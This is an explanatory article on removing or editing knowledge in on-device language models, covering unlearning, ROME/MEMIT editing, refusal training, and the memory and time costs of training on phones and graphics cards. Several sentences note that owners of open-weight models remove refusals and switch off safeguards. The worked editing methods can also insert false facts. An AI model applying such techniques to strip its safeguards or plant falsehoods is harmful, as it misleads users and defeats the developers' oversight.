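# Removing knowledge from AI models on consumer devices, and the security of models that users can modify

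## What can be changed in a model on a personal device, and who wants to change it

An on-device language model is an AI system that generates text and runs on the user's own phone, laptop or desktop instead of on a company's server. Such models are now ordinary consumer software. Google (2026) said that Gemini Nano, the model that comes with Android, reaches more than 140 million devices. Windows, Apple's operating systems and several browsers have their own models, and anyone with a decent graphics card can download others.

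Running a model locally keeps the user's text off the network, but it also gives control of the model to someone other than the company that trained it. That person may want to change the model, for example to remove personal information or to stop it refusing requests. Sometimes the company wants the change but can't access the copies on users' devices. In either case, the change is harder than deleting a row from a database, because a model doesn't store information in separate records.

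### The parts of a model

A model consists mostly of weights, numbers that are set during training and determine what text the model produces. Aion Instruct, the model to which Microsoft is moving Windows, has 2.3 billion of them, according to *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026). Nobody can identify a fact by looking at a single weight, and each weight affects answers on many subjects, so a change meant for one fact can disturb others.

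Training changes the model's weights. The standard procedure compares the model's output with example text, computes how each weight should change to bring the two closer (backpropagation), adjusts the weights, and repeats. Inference means running the finished model on a prompt, the text that a user or an app gives it, and does not change the weights. Typing an address into a chat therefore does not store it in the weights.

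An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a model while the model's original weights, called the base weights, stay frozen. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, an adapter takes up about 160 MB, and 100 to 1,000 examples are enough to teach a basic task.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on the device. Microsoft's coding model MAI Code 1.1 Flash has 137 billion weights, and 3-bit storage shrank it by nearly 80 percent, as NDTV Profit reported in *Microsoft Takes AI Directly To PCs With New Coding Model* (2026). Using fewer bits also rounds the weights more coarsely, which can erase small changes made to them.

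A neural processing unit (NPU) is a chip in many recent phones and laptops that does this low-precision arithmetic quickly and with little power. Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card* describes Phi Silica, the Windows model that Aion Instruct replaces, as designed for NPUs. Manufacturers build NPUs for inference, so a laptop that runs a model well may still be unable to train it.

### Removing, replacing and refusing

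Suppose Marta Lind is a private person, and a model gives her real home address when asked where she lives. Someone could change the model so that it no longer holds the address, so that it gives a different address, or so that it declines to answer.

Unlearning aims to produce a model that no longer holds the address. *FiCABU* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2025) sets the strict requirement that the deployed model behave as if the data had never influenced its weights. It splits the training data into a forget set, here every text containing Lind's address, and a retain set, which is everything else and on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Exact unlearning retrains the affected part without the forget set, so that the forget set has no influence on the result. This takes far too much computation for a whole modern model, but very little when the affected part is a small adapter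 that its owner can simply delete.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to imitate the result of retraining, and only tests can show whether it worked. One such method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, which Cho and colleagues build on, estimates how much each weight matters to the forget set and how much it matters to the training data overall. In one of their set-ups, it changes a weight only if the ratio of the first importance to the second is more than ten. It divides the weight by that ratio, so a weight with a ratio of twenty shrinks to a twentieth of its old value.

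The paper's own version starts with the layers nearest the output and stops once the forgetting is sufficient. On a small image classifier, averaged over all but two of the classes used, it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from about 97 percent to under 1 percent. But it also lowered accuracy on the remaining classes from about 97 to 93 percent. Forgetting is much easier to define for image recognition than for a language model, which can produce the same address in response to many different questions.

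Knowledge editing can make a model give a different address for someone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write an edit as a change to a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marta Lind, lives at, old address → new address). They also want edits to have locality, which means that unrelated answers, such as her neighbour's address, don't change, and generality, which means that the edit carries over to other ways of asking, such as where to send her a parcel. They distinguish editing from unlearning because unlearning targets particular training examples, while an edit updates a piece of general knowledge wherever it came from. Editing is an odd way to meet a privacy request, because the new address may well be someone else's home.

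Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use it to make models resist misuse even when they have dangerous knowledge. The training changes how the model responds when someone asks for that knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and further training can undo the change.

A single question often can't distinguish these outcomes, because a model that has lost the address and one that still contains it but doesn't reveal it can both reply "I don't know". A blocked answer also doesn't prove that anyone changed the weights, since a separate filter may have blocked it. Windows, for example, runs a content filter over both the prompt and the output of Phi Silica. Microsoft lets app developers adjust how strict the filter is, but they can't set it to allow the most severe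 material.

### Who wants the change

Some users want to remove their own data, or an unwelcome or outdated fact, from a private copy of a model. Suppose a translator has trained an adapter for a downloaded model on three years of her own email, and a client asks her to delete everything about him. She has both the weights and the emails, so she can list exactly what should be removed. Cho and colleagues argue for doing this kind of removal on the device, because the device often collected the data and sending it to a server to be forgotten exposes it again. If the removal fails, the harm is limited to the translator, or to her client if she shares the model or sells the laptop with the model still on it.

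A provider, meaning the organisation that trained the model and distributes it, faces a different problem when it must remove something from copies already on devices. For example, a woman named Lind might find that a phone's built-in model outputs her address, and she might invoke her legal right to erasure. The provider has the training data and the master copy of the weights, but the copies that answer questions about her are on other people's phones. The owners of those phones don't have the training text and usually don't know that she has complained. Lind is harmed if the removal goes wrong, but she has no control over the data, the weights or the phones.

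Some users change a model's safety behaviour, usually to stop it refusing requests. They have the weights and need only some examples of the answers they want, not anyone's personal data. They may have good reasons, as crime novelists do when a model refuses to help with their work. Any harm falls mostly on other people. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and that people have tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to switch off safeguards. People who install a modified model without knowing how it was changed are also at risk.

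The same method can suit one of these cases and be useless in another. The translator wants the removal to succeed and won't tamper with the model afterwards, so an unlearning method that a determined person could reverse may be enough for her. A provider has to assume that some owners will try to reverse it. In the case of safety behaviour, the safeguard is meant to stop the person who has the device.

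### Where the information sits

Anyone who has to remove information from an assistant on a laptop should check whether it is in the model's weights before choosing a method. Often it is instead in text that the ordinary software around the model stores and feeds to the model at inference.

| Where the information sits | What gets rid of it | Weight change? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, including standing instructions from the app or user | Edit the text | No |
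| Saved conversations and "memories" | Delete the entries | No |
| A search index over files, mail or notes | Delete the document and its index entry | No |
| A personal adapter | Delete it, or retrain it without the data | Yes |
| Base weights | Unlearning, editing, or a new model from the provider | Yes |

The search index causes the most confusion. In the common design, retrieval-augmented generation, the software finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. An answer about the user's tax return can then read as if the model knew the return's contents, but Wang and colleagues point out that retrieval does not change the knowledge inside the model. Deleting the return from its folder may not keep it out of later answers if the index has kept its own copy of the text.

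In October 2026, according to NDTV Profit, Microsoft announced that its Copilot assistant would be able to use relevant files and recent activity on a PC, with the user's permission. Unlearning would be the wrong way to stop Copilot from repeating information from those files.

Makers of built-in models say that their users' private data does not end up in the base weights. Apple, for example, states that it does not train its models on users' private personal data or interactions. If that is true, the iPhone's model cannot have learned an address from someone dictating it to Siri. It could still have learned the address from a public web page, because Apple does train on publicly available information.

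The practical way to find where a model gets a piece of information, such as an address, is to remove the possible sources one at a time and ask again after each step. The user starts a new conversation with no history, clears any standing instructions, turns off access to files and memory, unloads the adapter, and disconnects the network. If the model stops giving the address when the adapter is unloaded, the adapter was probably supplying it. If the model still gives the address after every step, either the address is in the base weights or the model is guessing correctly. A model's failure to give the address in reply to one question is only weak evidence that the weights don't contain it.

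### Which models a user can alter

If the information does turn out to be in the weights, what happens next depends on who controls them.

Users have complete control over an open-weight model they have downloaded. Bengio and colleagues define an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can freely download, and note that the original developer can then neither oversee nor control what people do with it. Getting one takes no expertise. In Windows Central's *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, the writer had a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 running on a laptop about five minutes after starting to download the software. Other current open-weight models include Google's Gemma 4 and the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and which Microsoft says Windows will support on PCs with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip. Anyone with a copy of such a model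 can retrain it, edit it, attach adapters or remove its refusals, though their machine may not be able to handle the training.

Models that come with an operating system or browser are stored on the user's disk, but the provider manages them. In late 2026 these include Apple's AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Core Advanced, Gemini Nano in Android and Chrome, and Aion Instruct, which Microsoft planned to bring to Windows in stages between late November 2026 and late January 2027. The provider changes a model by replacing it with a new version. For example, Microsoft delivers new versions of Phi Silica to PCs as Windows component updates, such as *KB5096573*.

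Chrome downloads a complete new model for every update, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), because computing and applying the differences between two such large files can be slow. It switches to the new model while the browser is running, and deletes the model if disk space runs low. A provider that wants to remove something from the model can therefore do so through an ordinary update, at least on devices that accept updates. If a user managed to modify the file herself, her changes would last only until the next version.

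App developers have had a narrower way to change built-in models, through adapters, but support for these is ending on one platform and unsettled on another. Apple's toolkit stops at version 26 of its operating systems, and a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, confirms that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* documents the process, but Al-Joundi warns that apps with custom LoRA adapters will need work when Aion Instruct arrives. An adapter fits only the base model it was trained for. It also cannot remove anything from a built-in model, because it can suppress an answer but leaves the base weights unchanged.

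Users cannot modify models that run only on a server. Apple's AFM 3 Cloud Pro, for example, which handles the most demanding requests, runs on Nvidia hardware in Google's data centres. Users of such a model can only delete saved conversations and ask the provider to act.

These categories describe copies of a model, so one model can fall into two of them. Aion Instruct is built into Microsoft's Edge browser and is also a free download under the permissive MIT licence (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*). Removing an address from the downloaded copy does not change the copy inside Edge. Similarly, Gemma 4 is the base for the next generation of Gemini Nano, but an edit to one does not change the other. A single application can also offer models from different categories. The Opera One browser now offers Mac users both Gemma and Apple's own on-device model (Mendes,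 2026, *Opera One now lets Mac users run Apple’s AI model*).

Some assistants also choose automatically between a local model and a server model. Microsoft has announced that its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, will make this choice for each task. On such a system, a user can remove a fact from the local model's weights and still get that fact from the server model.

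## Working out whether a device has the memory and time

A user who controls a model's weights may not have a device that can train them. Training takes several times as much memory as inference, and a phone that generates an answer in seconds can need a whole night for a small training run. It helps to estimate the memory and time needed before starting, because the operating system may shut down a run that uses too much memory, and a slow run can drain the battery before it finishes.

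### What training has to hold in memory

Training software keeps four kinds of numbers in memory:

memory = weights + gradients + optimiser state + stored activations

Backpropagation computes one number, called a gradient, for each weight being trained. The optimiser turns these gradients into changes to the weights, and the usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every trained weight. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes between prompt and output. During inference, the device can discard them almost immediately, but during training it needs them later for backpropagation.

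*MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that 16-bit training needs 16 GB of memory for every billion weights, or 16 bytes per weight. One common way of training uses exactly this much, with 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two averages. Training a model with 3 billion weights then takes about 48 GB, plus memory for activations. Storing the same model at 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight takes only 1.5 GB.

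| Weights in the model | Full 16-bit training, before activations | 16-bit weights alone | 4-bit weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 GB | 2 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 3 billion | 48 GB | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | 432 GB | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |

Real 4-bit files are larger than the last column shows, because each group of weights also needs a scale to convert its 4-bit codes back into ordinary numbers, and some parts of the model often stay at 16 bits. In *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that took up 5.5 GB.

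Geng and colleagues put the memory of typical phones in 2025 at 4 to 16 GB. Laptops commonly have 16 or 32 GB. Consumer graphics cards range from about 8 GB to the 32 GB of Nvidia's RTX 5090, and the older RTX 4090 has 24 GB. Full training of a 3-billion-weight model needs 48 GB, which is more than any of these devices have, apart from a few unusually large laptops.

An app can't use all of a phone's memory either. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) found that iOS shut down the training app when its memory use reached about 6 GB on an iPhone 17 Pro, which has 12 GB. The app had Apple's special permission to use more memory than usual. On an iPhone 16 Pro with 8 GB, Tan and colleagues had 5.3 GB available.

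### Making the sum smaller

Training an adapter instead of the whole model removes most of the gradients and optimiser state. A typical adapter for a 3-billion-weight model has about 15 million weights, which need about 0.24 GB at 16 bytes each. The frozen base weights can stay at 4 bits, as in QLoRA. The user can merge the finished adapter into the base weights, but rounding the result to 4 bits may undo part of the change.

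Activations are then the largest use of memory that the user can still reduce. They grow with the length of the training text, which software counts in tokens that average about three quarters of an English word. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by keeping only the activations that pass between the model's layers and recomputing the others in each layer when backpropagation reaches it.

Geyko and colleagues trained an adapter on the iPhone 17 Pro for SmolLM3-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion weights, with and without checkpointing. Without checkpointing, training on 256-token texts took 4.7 GB of memory, and iOS shut the app down at 512 tokens. With checkpointing, 256 tokens took 2.4 GB and 1,024 tokens took 4.1 GB, but training ran 15 to 23 percent slower. That works out to roughly 10 MB per token without checkpointing and 2 to 3 MB with it, plus a little under 2 GB for the model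 itself.

A larger model leaves much less room for text. On the same phone, Qwen3-8B trained on texts of up to 256 tokens, but iOS shut the app down at 512. Only 0.3 percent of the product reviews in the training data fitted into 256 tokens once the team had added the instructions and some earlier reviews by the same user.

### Backpropagation one block at a time

Two Apple researchers, Song and Tang (2025), reduced memory use much further in *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*. They aimed for less than 1 GB because phones give background apps less memory. Their method also trains an adapter on a 4-bit model with checkpointing, but it leaves nearly everything else in the phone's storage until the calculation needs it.

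1. The developer compresses the base weights to 4 bits and splits the model into blocks, one for each layer plus the final steps that choose the next token. For each block, the developer also prepares one small program that runs it forwards and one that differentiates it.
2. In the forward pass, the app loads the weights of one block, expands them to ordinary precision and runs the block. It saves the block's output to storage as a checkpoint, drops the weights and moves to the next block.
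3. After the last block, the app measures the error and works backwards. For each block it loads the weights again, along with the checkpoint that went into that block, and recomputes the block's activations.
4. It then computes the gradient for the adapter weights in that block, which it keeps, and the gradient for the block's input, which it passes to the block before.
5. When it reaches the first block, the optimiser uses the collected gradients to update the adapter.

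Working this way gives the same gradients as ordinary backpropagation because of the chain rule. If a block turns input x into output y, and E is the error of the whole model, then

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

The first factor on the right comes from the block after the current one, and the second depends only on the current block. The app never needs two blocks in memory at once, so peak memory depends on the largest block, not the whole model. In practice the largest is the final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary.

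Song and Tang measured single training steps on an iPhone 15 Pro Max with 8 GB of memory, using one text of 256 tokens at a time.

| Model | Time per step | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.85 s | 320 MB |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.09 s | 460 MB |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.96 s | 662 MB |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.48 s | 569 MB |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.58 s | 1,029 MB |

The largest model slightly exceeds the 1 GB target. Longer texts take more time and memory. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, going from 128 to 1,024 tokens increased the time per step from 6.9 to 34.4 seconds and the memory from 405 to 994 MB. Song and Tang therefore recommend the method for short texts, such as messages and brief emails.

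The method uses less memory but takes more time. For most of the models, expanding the compressed weights took about a third of the forward pass. The 3-billion-weight model took about six times as long per token as SmolLM3-3B did in Geyko and colleagues' runs, which kept the whole model in memory. Part of that difference is due to the phones, because the iPhone 17 Pro's graphics processor has special units for multiplying matrices and the older phone's doesn't.

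*Memory-Efficient Structured Backpropagation for On-Device LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a later version that saves more memory by recomputing one more intermediate result inside the adapter instead of storing it. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, it used 49 percent less memory on average than Apple's method and produced identical gradients.

### Estimating the change without backpropagation

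Before Apple's method, researchers who wanted to train language models on phones mostly tried to avoid backpropagation. PocketLLM, a system from the phone maker OPPO, used a technique called MeZO (memory-efficient zeroth-order optimisation), which only ever runs the model forwards. MeZO changes all the trained weights slightly in a random direction, measures the error, changes them by the same amount in the opposite direction, and measures the error again. The difference shows whether that direction makes the model better or worse:

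$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(w+\mu u)-L(w-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u$$

Here w stands for the trained weights, u for the random direction, μ for the size of the change and L for the error on the training text. Suppose μ is 0.01, and L is 2.31 at w + μu and 2.29 at w − μu. The slope along u is then 0.02 divided by 0.02, or 1, so the optimiser moves the weights slightly against u. It then picks a new direction and repeats the process. The software can regenerate each direction from a random seed instead of storing it, so the procedure needs little more memory than inference.

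This suits NPUs because it needs only inference. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MobiEdit*, also argue that it copes better with quantized weights. Backpropagation compounds rounding errors as it works back through the layers, while the formula above only compares two final errors. But their calculation treats the rounding error in each forward run as a fixed amount, even though they say that it also builds up from layer to layer.

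The saved memory can be used to fine-tune a larger model. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) compares MeZO with backpropagation under the same memory limit and finds that MeZO reaches higher accuracy if the user has enough time.

Time is the main problem, because a single step makes very little useful progress. Each pair of runs measures the slope in only one direction out of millions. With d trained weights, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√d with the true gradient, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. For 4 million weights, that is 0.0005. The paper on the structured version of Apple's method reports a measured similarity of 0.001 for MeZO.

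Song and Tang say MeZO needs 10 to 100 times as many steps as backpropagation. On their iPhone, a MeZO step for Qwen2.5 3B took 10.28 seconds and used 554 MB, compared with 17.96 seconds and 662 MB for backpropagation. At those speeds, 1,000 steps of backpropagation would take about 5 hours, 10,000 steps of MeZO would take 29 hours, and 100,000 would take 12 days. Even after 100,000 steps, MeZO's models had higher error than those trained with 1,000 steps of backpropagation. Song and Tang ran that comparison on a server, with text from Wikipedia. On the phone, they measured only the time and memory per step.

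In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on a test in which the model picks tags for movies. Llama 3.2 3B scored 32 percent before training, 35 percent after MeZO and 61 percent after backpropagation. They ran MeZO on a desktop graphics card and backpropagation on a phone.

Their work also weakened the argument that NPUs favour forward-only methods. A training step with an adapter and checkpointing multiplies by the frozen weights in the forward pass, when recomputing activations, and in the backward pass. They wrote software that does all three multiplications on the NPU, using the copy of the weights already loaded there for inference. The phone's main processor handles the adapter and the optimiser. On a OnePlus 13T running Qwen3.5-4B, one step took 62 seconds, compared with 251 on the main processor alone.

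But their system needs a phone with a lot of memory. On phones with 16 GB, the weights took 4.7 GB and the rest of the training took up to 4.6 GB more. The team couldn't store Qwen3.5-4B at 4 bits for training, because its gradients then differed almost completely from the full-precision ones. They attribute this sensitivity to layers that carry information, and therefore rounding errors, from each token to every later one. SmolLM3-3B trained well at 4 bits, so a user should check whether their particular model does too.

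Tan and colleagues have since made forward-only training more practical by choosing better directions in which to vary the model. They vary a set of scaling factors inside the model's weight matrices instead of the much larger set of weights in an adapter. In a test on arithmetic puzzles, random changes to a LoRA adapter stopped improving the model after about 50 rounds, while changes to the scaling factors were still improving it at round 125. Having fewer values to train wasn't enough on its own, since another method with exactly as many ended with the lowest accuracy.

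They also trained the 5.5 GB Llama model on an iPhone 16 Pro. The app read layers from storage as it needed them, so memory use peaked at 3.5 GB. Twenty rounds of training took 10.4 hours. The model's error on the user's held-out records fell from 0.85 to 0.19, and it answered 8 of 15 test questions correctly, up from 5. These results come from one user and a very small test. Training produced a file of a few megabytes that, like an adapter, leaves the base weights unchanged.

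### Time, heat and battery

A user can predict how long a run will take from the number of tokens in it. In Geyko and colleagues' complete runs on the iPhone 17 Pro, training took about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules per token, counting every pass over the data.

Suppose the translator with the email adapter wants to retrain it on that phone without her client's messages, using a model of the same size. If 2,000 emails averaging 250 tokens remain, and she trains on each three times, the run has 1.5 million tokens. It will take about 4.7 hours and use about 60 kilojoules. A full battery can supply about 52 kilojoules for training, so she has to plug the phone in. Unlearning from the base weights usually takes more tokens for the same amount of data to forget, because the software also has to process the retain set.

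These rates already allow for heat. The plugged-in runs began at about 166 tokens per second and settled at 83 to 89, because iOS slows the chip down when it gets hot. Half of that drop came within about six minutes, so an estimate based on the first few minutes would be about half the actual running time. Song and Tang timed only ten repetitions of a step, so a long run on their phone would probably slow down too.

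Pausing to let the phone cool doesn't speed up training. Geyko and colleagues tried pausing for one second or three seconds after each step, and resting for two minutes after every ten minutes of training. All three schedules completed fewer steps per hour than continuous training.

Better software and a smaller adapter do reduce training time. Geyko and colleagues found that MLX, Apple's machine learning library, contained a fast but faulty routine for the backward pass over quantized weights and never used it. Their repair made a complete run 1.47 times as fast and saved a third of the energy. MLX has included the repair since version 0.32.3. Of ten other packages they examined, only one had an equivalent. They also found that putting the adapter on only the last 18 of 36 layers reduced the time by about 40 percent, because backpropagation can stop there. For removing knowledge, this only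 makes sense if those later layers can produce the change.

Heat is just as much of a problem on Android. Zheng and colleagues ran a nightly 1.48-million-token update of Qwen3.5-4B on two OnePlus phones in 7.8 to 9 hours, but they attached an external cooler. Without the cooler, the newer phone reached Android's "severe" temperature level after about 18 minutes. Automatic pauses kept it cool enough to continue at 27 tokens per second, but the whole update would take about 15 hours at that speed. Training used 0.23 joules per token, so the full update needs roughly six times the energy that an iPhone 17 Pro battery holds.

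Geng and colleagues built MobileFineTuner, a free tool for training small models on Android phones. Most training software needs the Python programming language, which Android doesn't support directly. PocketLLM got around this by running Python inside a separate terminal app. When Geng and colleagues tried the same approach, a training step took 489 seconds, compared with 107 in MobileFineTuner.

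Most of the tests ran on an iQOO 15 phone with 16 GB of memory. Training an adapter for Qwen2.5 0.5B on a set of school science questions took 7.8 hours and 22 kilojoules. Gemma 3 1B needed 35.5 hours, 103 kilojoules and 8.9 GB of memory for the same questions. Training Gemma on a larger set of exam questions took 143 hours, almost six days, and its accuracy rose from 24.6 to 27.5 percent. Guessing would give about 25 percent.

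Apple's method needed 569 MB of memory to train Gemma 3 1B. Geng and colleagues needed sixteen times as much, only partly because they trained on four times as many tokens per step. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it will fit in memory unless you know which software will train it.

On two Huawei phones with 8 GB of memory, several models ran out of memory until the team turned on some of MobileFineTuner's memory-saving features, which include checkpointing and moving inactive weights to storage. The software can also slow training to save battery. In one test, it increased the time per step from about 5 minutes to 10 once the charge fell below 60 percent.

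The team also tested MobileFineTuner outside the laboratory, with 28 students who used a health assistant for three months. Their phones retrained Qwen2.5 0.5B at night on data from their smartwatches. This is good evidence that regular training is practical for a model of that size, though most phone assistants use larger models.

### Background work and storage wear

Ideally a phone would train overnight while it charges with the screen off. Geyko and colleagues couldn't do this on the iPhone 17 Pro. iOS lets apps use the graphics processor in the background only through a special kind of task, which that phone didn't support. An ordinary background task lost access within seconds, so they had to keep the app open and the screen on for the whole run.

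Android is less restrictive because it lets an app continue a long task while the user does something else. Zheng and colleagues' software saves its progress after each training step, so it can stop when the user needs the phone and resume later. In their tests, interrupted runs produced exactly the same adapter as uninterrupted ones. Any long run on a phone should save its progress like this, because the operating system can shut it down at any time.

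Lu and colleagues warn that frequent swapping between memory and storage shortens the life of a phone's storage. Reading causes little wear compared with writing, so loading frozen weights repeatedly is mostly harmless, but saving checkpoints to storage involves writing. For SmolLM3-3B, Geyko and colleagues measured 8.1 MB for each checkpoint at 1,024 tokens. If an app wrote all 36 checkpoints to storage at every step, 1,000 steps would write about 0.3 TB. Full training of a model that size would write 6 TB over the same number of steps, because the app would have to write back 6 GB of changed weights at each one. An occasional adapter run is therefore unlikely to cause much wear, but nightly runs over several years could.

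### The same budget for a 24 GB graphics card

A desktop computer with a 24 GB graphics card avoids most of the restrictions on phones. It has mains power and proper cooling, and the operating system doesn't stop a program for running in the background. The screen and other programs use some of the card's memory, so a sensible estimate of the usable memory is about 22 GB.

Full 16-bit training still takes 16 bytes per weight, which limits the card to models of about 1.3 billion weights, and activations lower that limit further. A 3-billion-weight model would need twice the card's memory. But the card has ample memory to train an adapter for that model, even with the base weights at 16 bits. The weights take 6 GB and the adapter about 0.24 GB. At the 10 MB per token measured on the iPhone, texts of 1,024 tokens add about 10 GB without checkpointing, for a total of around 17 GB. Checkpointing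 would bring the total below 10 GB.

For an 8-billion-weight model, 16-bit weights take 16 GB and leave about 6 GB, which is enough for short texts with checkpointing. 4-bit weights leave much more room. Geyko and colleagues' measurements for Qwen3-8B come to about 4 MB per token with checkpointing, so texts of 2,048 tokens would bring the total with 4-bit weights to 12 or 13 GB. A 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits takes at least 13.5 GB and probably 15 or more, so it may fit with short texts, but with little margin.

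These estimates are scaled up from measurements on phones, and desktop software can need more memory. For example, Geyko and colleagues note that bitsandbytes, a popular library for this kind of training, expands each 4-bit weight matrix to full precision for the backward pass. The same approach added 1.1 to 1.5 GB to peak memory use when they tried it on their iPhone.

The safest check is a short trial. To find the peak memory use, the user can run about fifty steps with the longest text in the training data and watch how much memory the card uses. To estimate how long the full run will take, the user can time another fifty steps on typical texts and multiply the average time per step by the number of steps in the full run. On a phone, the timing should start only after about 40 minutes of continuous training, once the chip has slowed down.

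## Changing a single fact

Correcting one fact takes much less computation than training an adapter overnight. The software changes only one matrix of weights, and it can calculate most of that change directly. This approach is called locate-and-edit, because it first finds where a model retrieves facts about a subject and then changes what the model retrieves. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which most of these methods build on.

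### From a name to a new answer

Suppose a model completes "Marta Lind lives in" with "Oslo", and its owner wants to change that to "Bergen". Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part ends by multiplying a vector by a matrix W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table, in which the input vector is a key that identifies the subject and the output vector is a value that represents what the model has learned about that subject. ROME then changes the fact in four steps.

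1. **Find the layer.** The software runs the model normally on the sentence and saves all the activations. It runs the model again with random noise added to the name, which usually spoils the answer. It then repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved activation. If restoring an activation brings back "Oslo", that activation matters to the fact.
2. **Compute the key.** The software puts the name after 50 short pieces of random text and averages the vectors that enter W at the name's last token. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name.
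3. **Find the value.** The software searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Bergen". It also penalises changes to the way the model continues "Marta Lind is a", so that the rest of what the model knows about her stays the same. No weights change during this step.
4. **Update the matrix.** The software changes W so that the key from step 2 gives the value from step 3.

The first step, called causal tracing, pointed to the middle layers. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

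But tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that tracing results only very weakly predict where an edit will succeed, including in several variants of the editing problem. Users can often skip tracing anyway. For example, Liu, Xu and colleagues took their choice of layers from EasyEdit, a free editing toolkit, in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025).

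### The update worked by hand

The last step uses a formula. If k\* is the key and v\* the new value, the edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the value the owner wants and the value W gives now. C is a covariance matrix that describes which keys the model commonly uses, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. The formula is called a rank-one update because it adds the product of two vectors.

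A matrix with four entries is enough to show what happens. Let C be the identity matrix, so that it has no effect, and let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad k_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_*=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

At first W turns the key into (2, 1), so the difference from the target is (−2, 0). The denominator is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. The edited matrix is therefore

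$$\hat{W}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}-2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, −1), at right angles to it | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 0), partly overlapping | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

The edited key now gives the target, and the key at right angles to it still gives its old output. The edit also changed the output of the third key, (1, 0), which belongs to a subject that nobody meant to edit. This collateral damage occurs because the third key overlaps with the edited key by half and therefore receives half of the change.

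The covariance matrix C affects which other outputs the edit changes. Suppose the first component of the model's keys is typically three times as large as the second, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The same edit then changes the output for (1, 0) only slightly, from (2, 0) to (1.8, 0). But the output for (1, −1), which the edit left unchanged before, goes from (2, −1) to (3.6, −1). The formula protects the directions that the model uses most, but allows larger changes in the others.

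In a real model this works fairly well for one edit. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false facts to insert into models. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in every case, and in 96.4 percent of cases when they rephrased the prompt. They also checked similar subjects for which the old answer was right. The right answer still had the higher probability for 75.4 percent of these, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4 percent.

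### Several facts, and repeated edits

Suppose the owner of the small matrix above notices the damage and makes a second edit so that (1, 0) gives (2, 0) again. The matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the first key, (1, 1), now gives (1, 1), which is halfway back to its old output. The second edit has partly undone the first.

The same thing happens in language models. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes successive edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. As the edits accumulated, the model's answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse, and it lost some of the earlier edits.

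MEMIT reduces this problem by calculating many edits together. It looks for the change that best fits all the new facts and the old ones at once, and it spreads the change over several layers. For the small matrix, solving for both keys together gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

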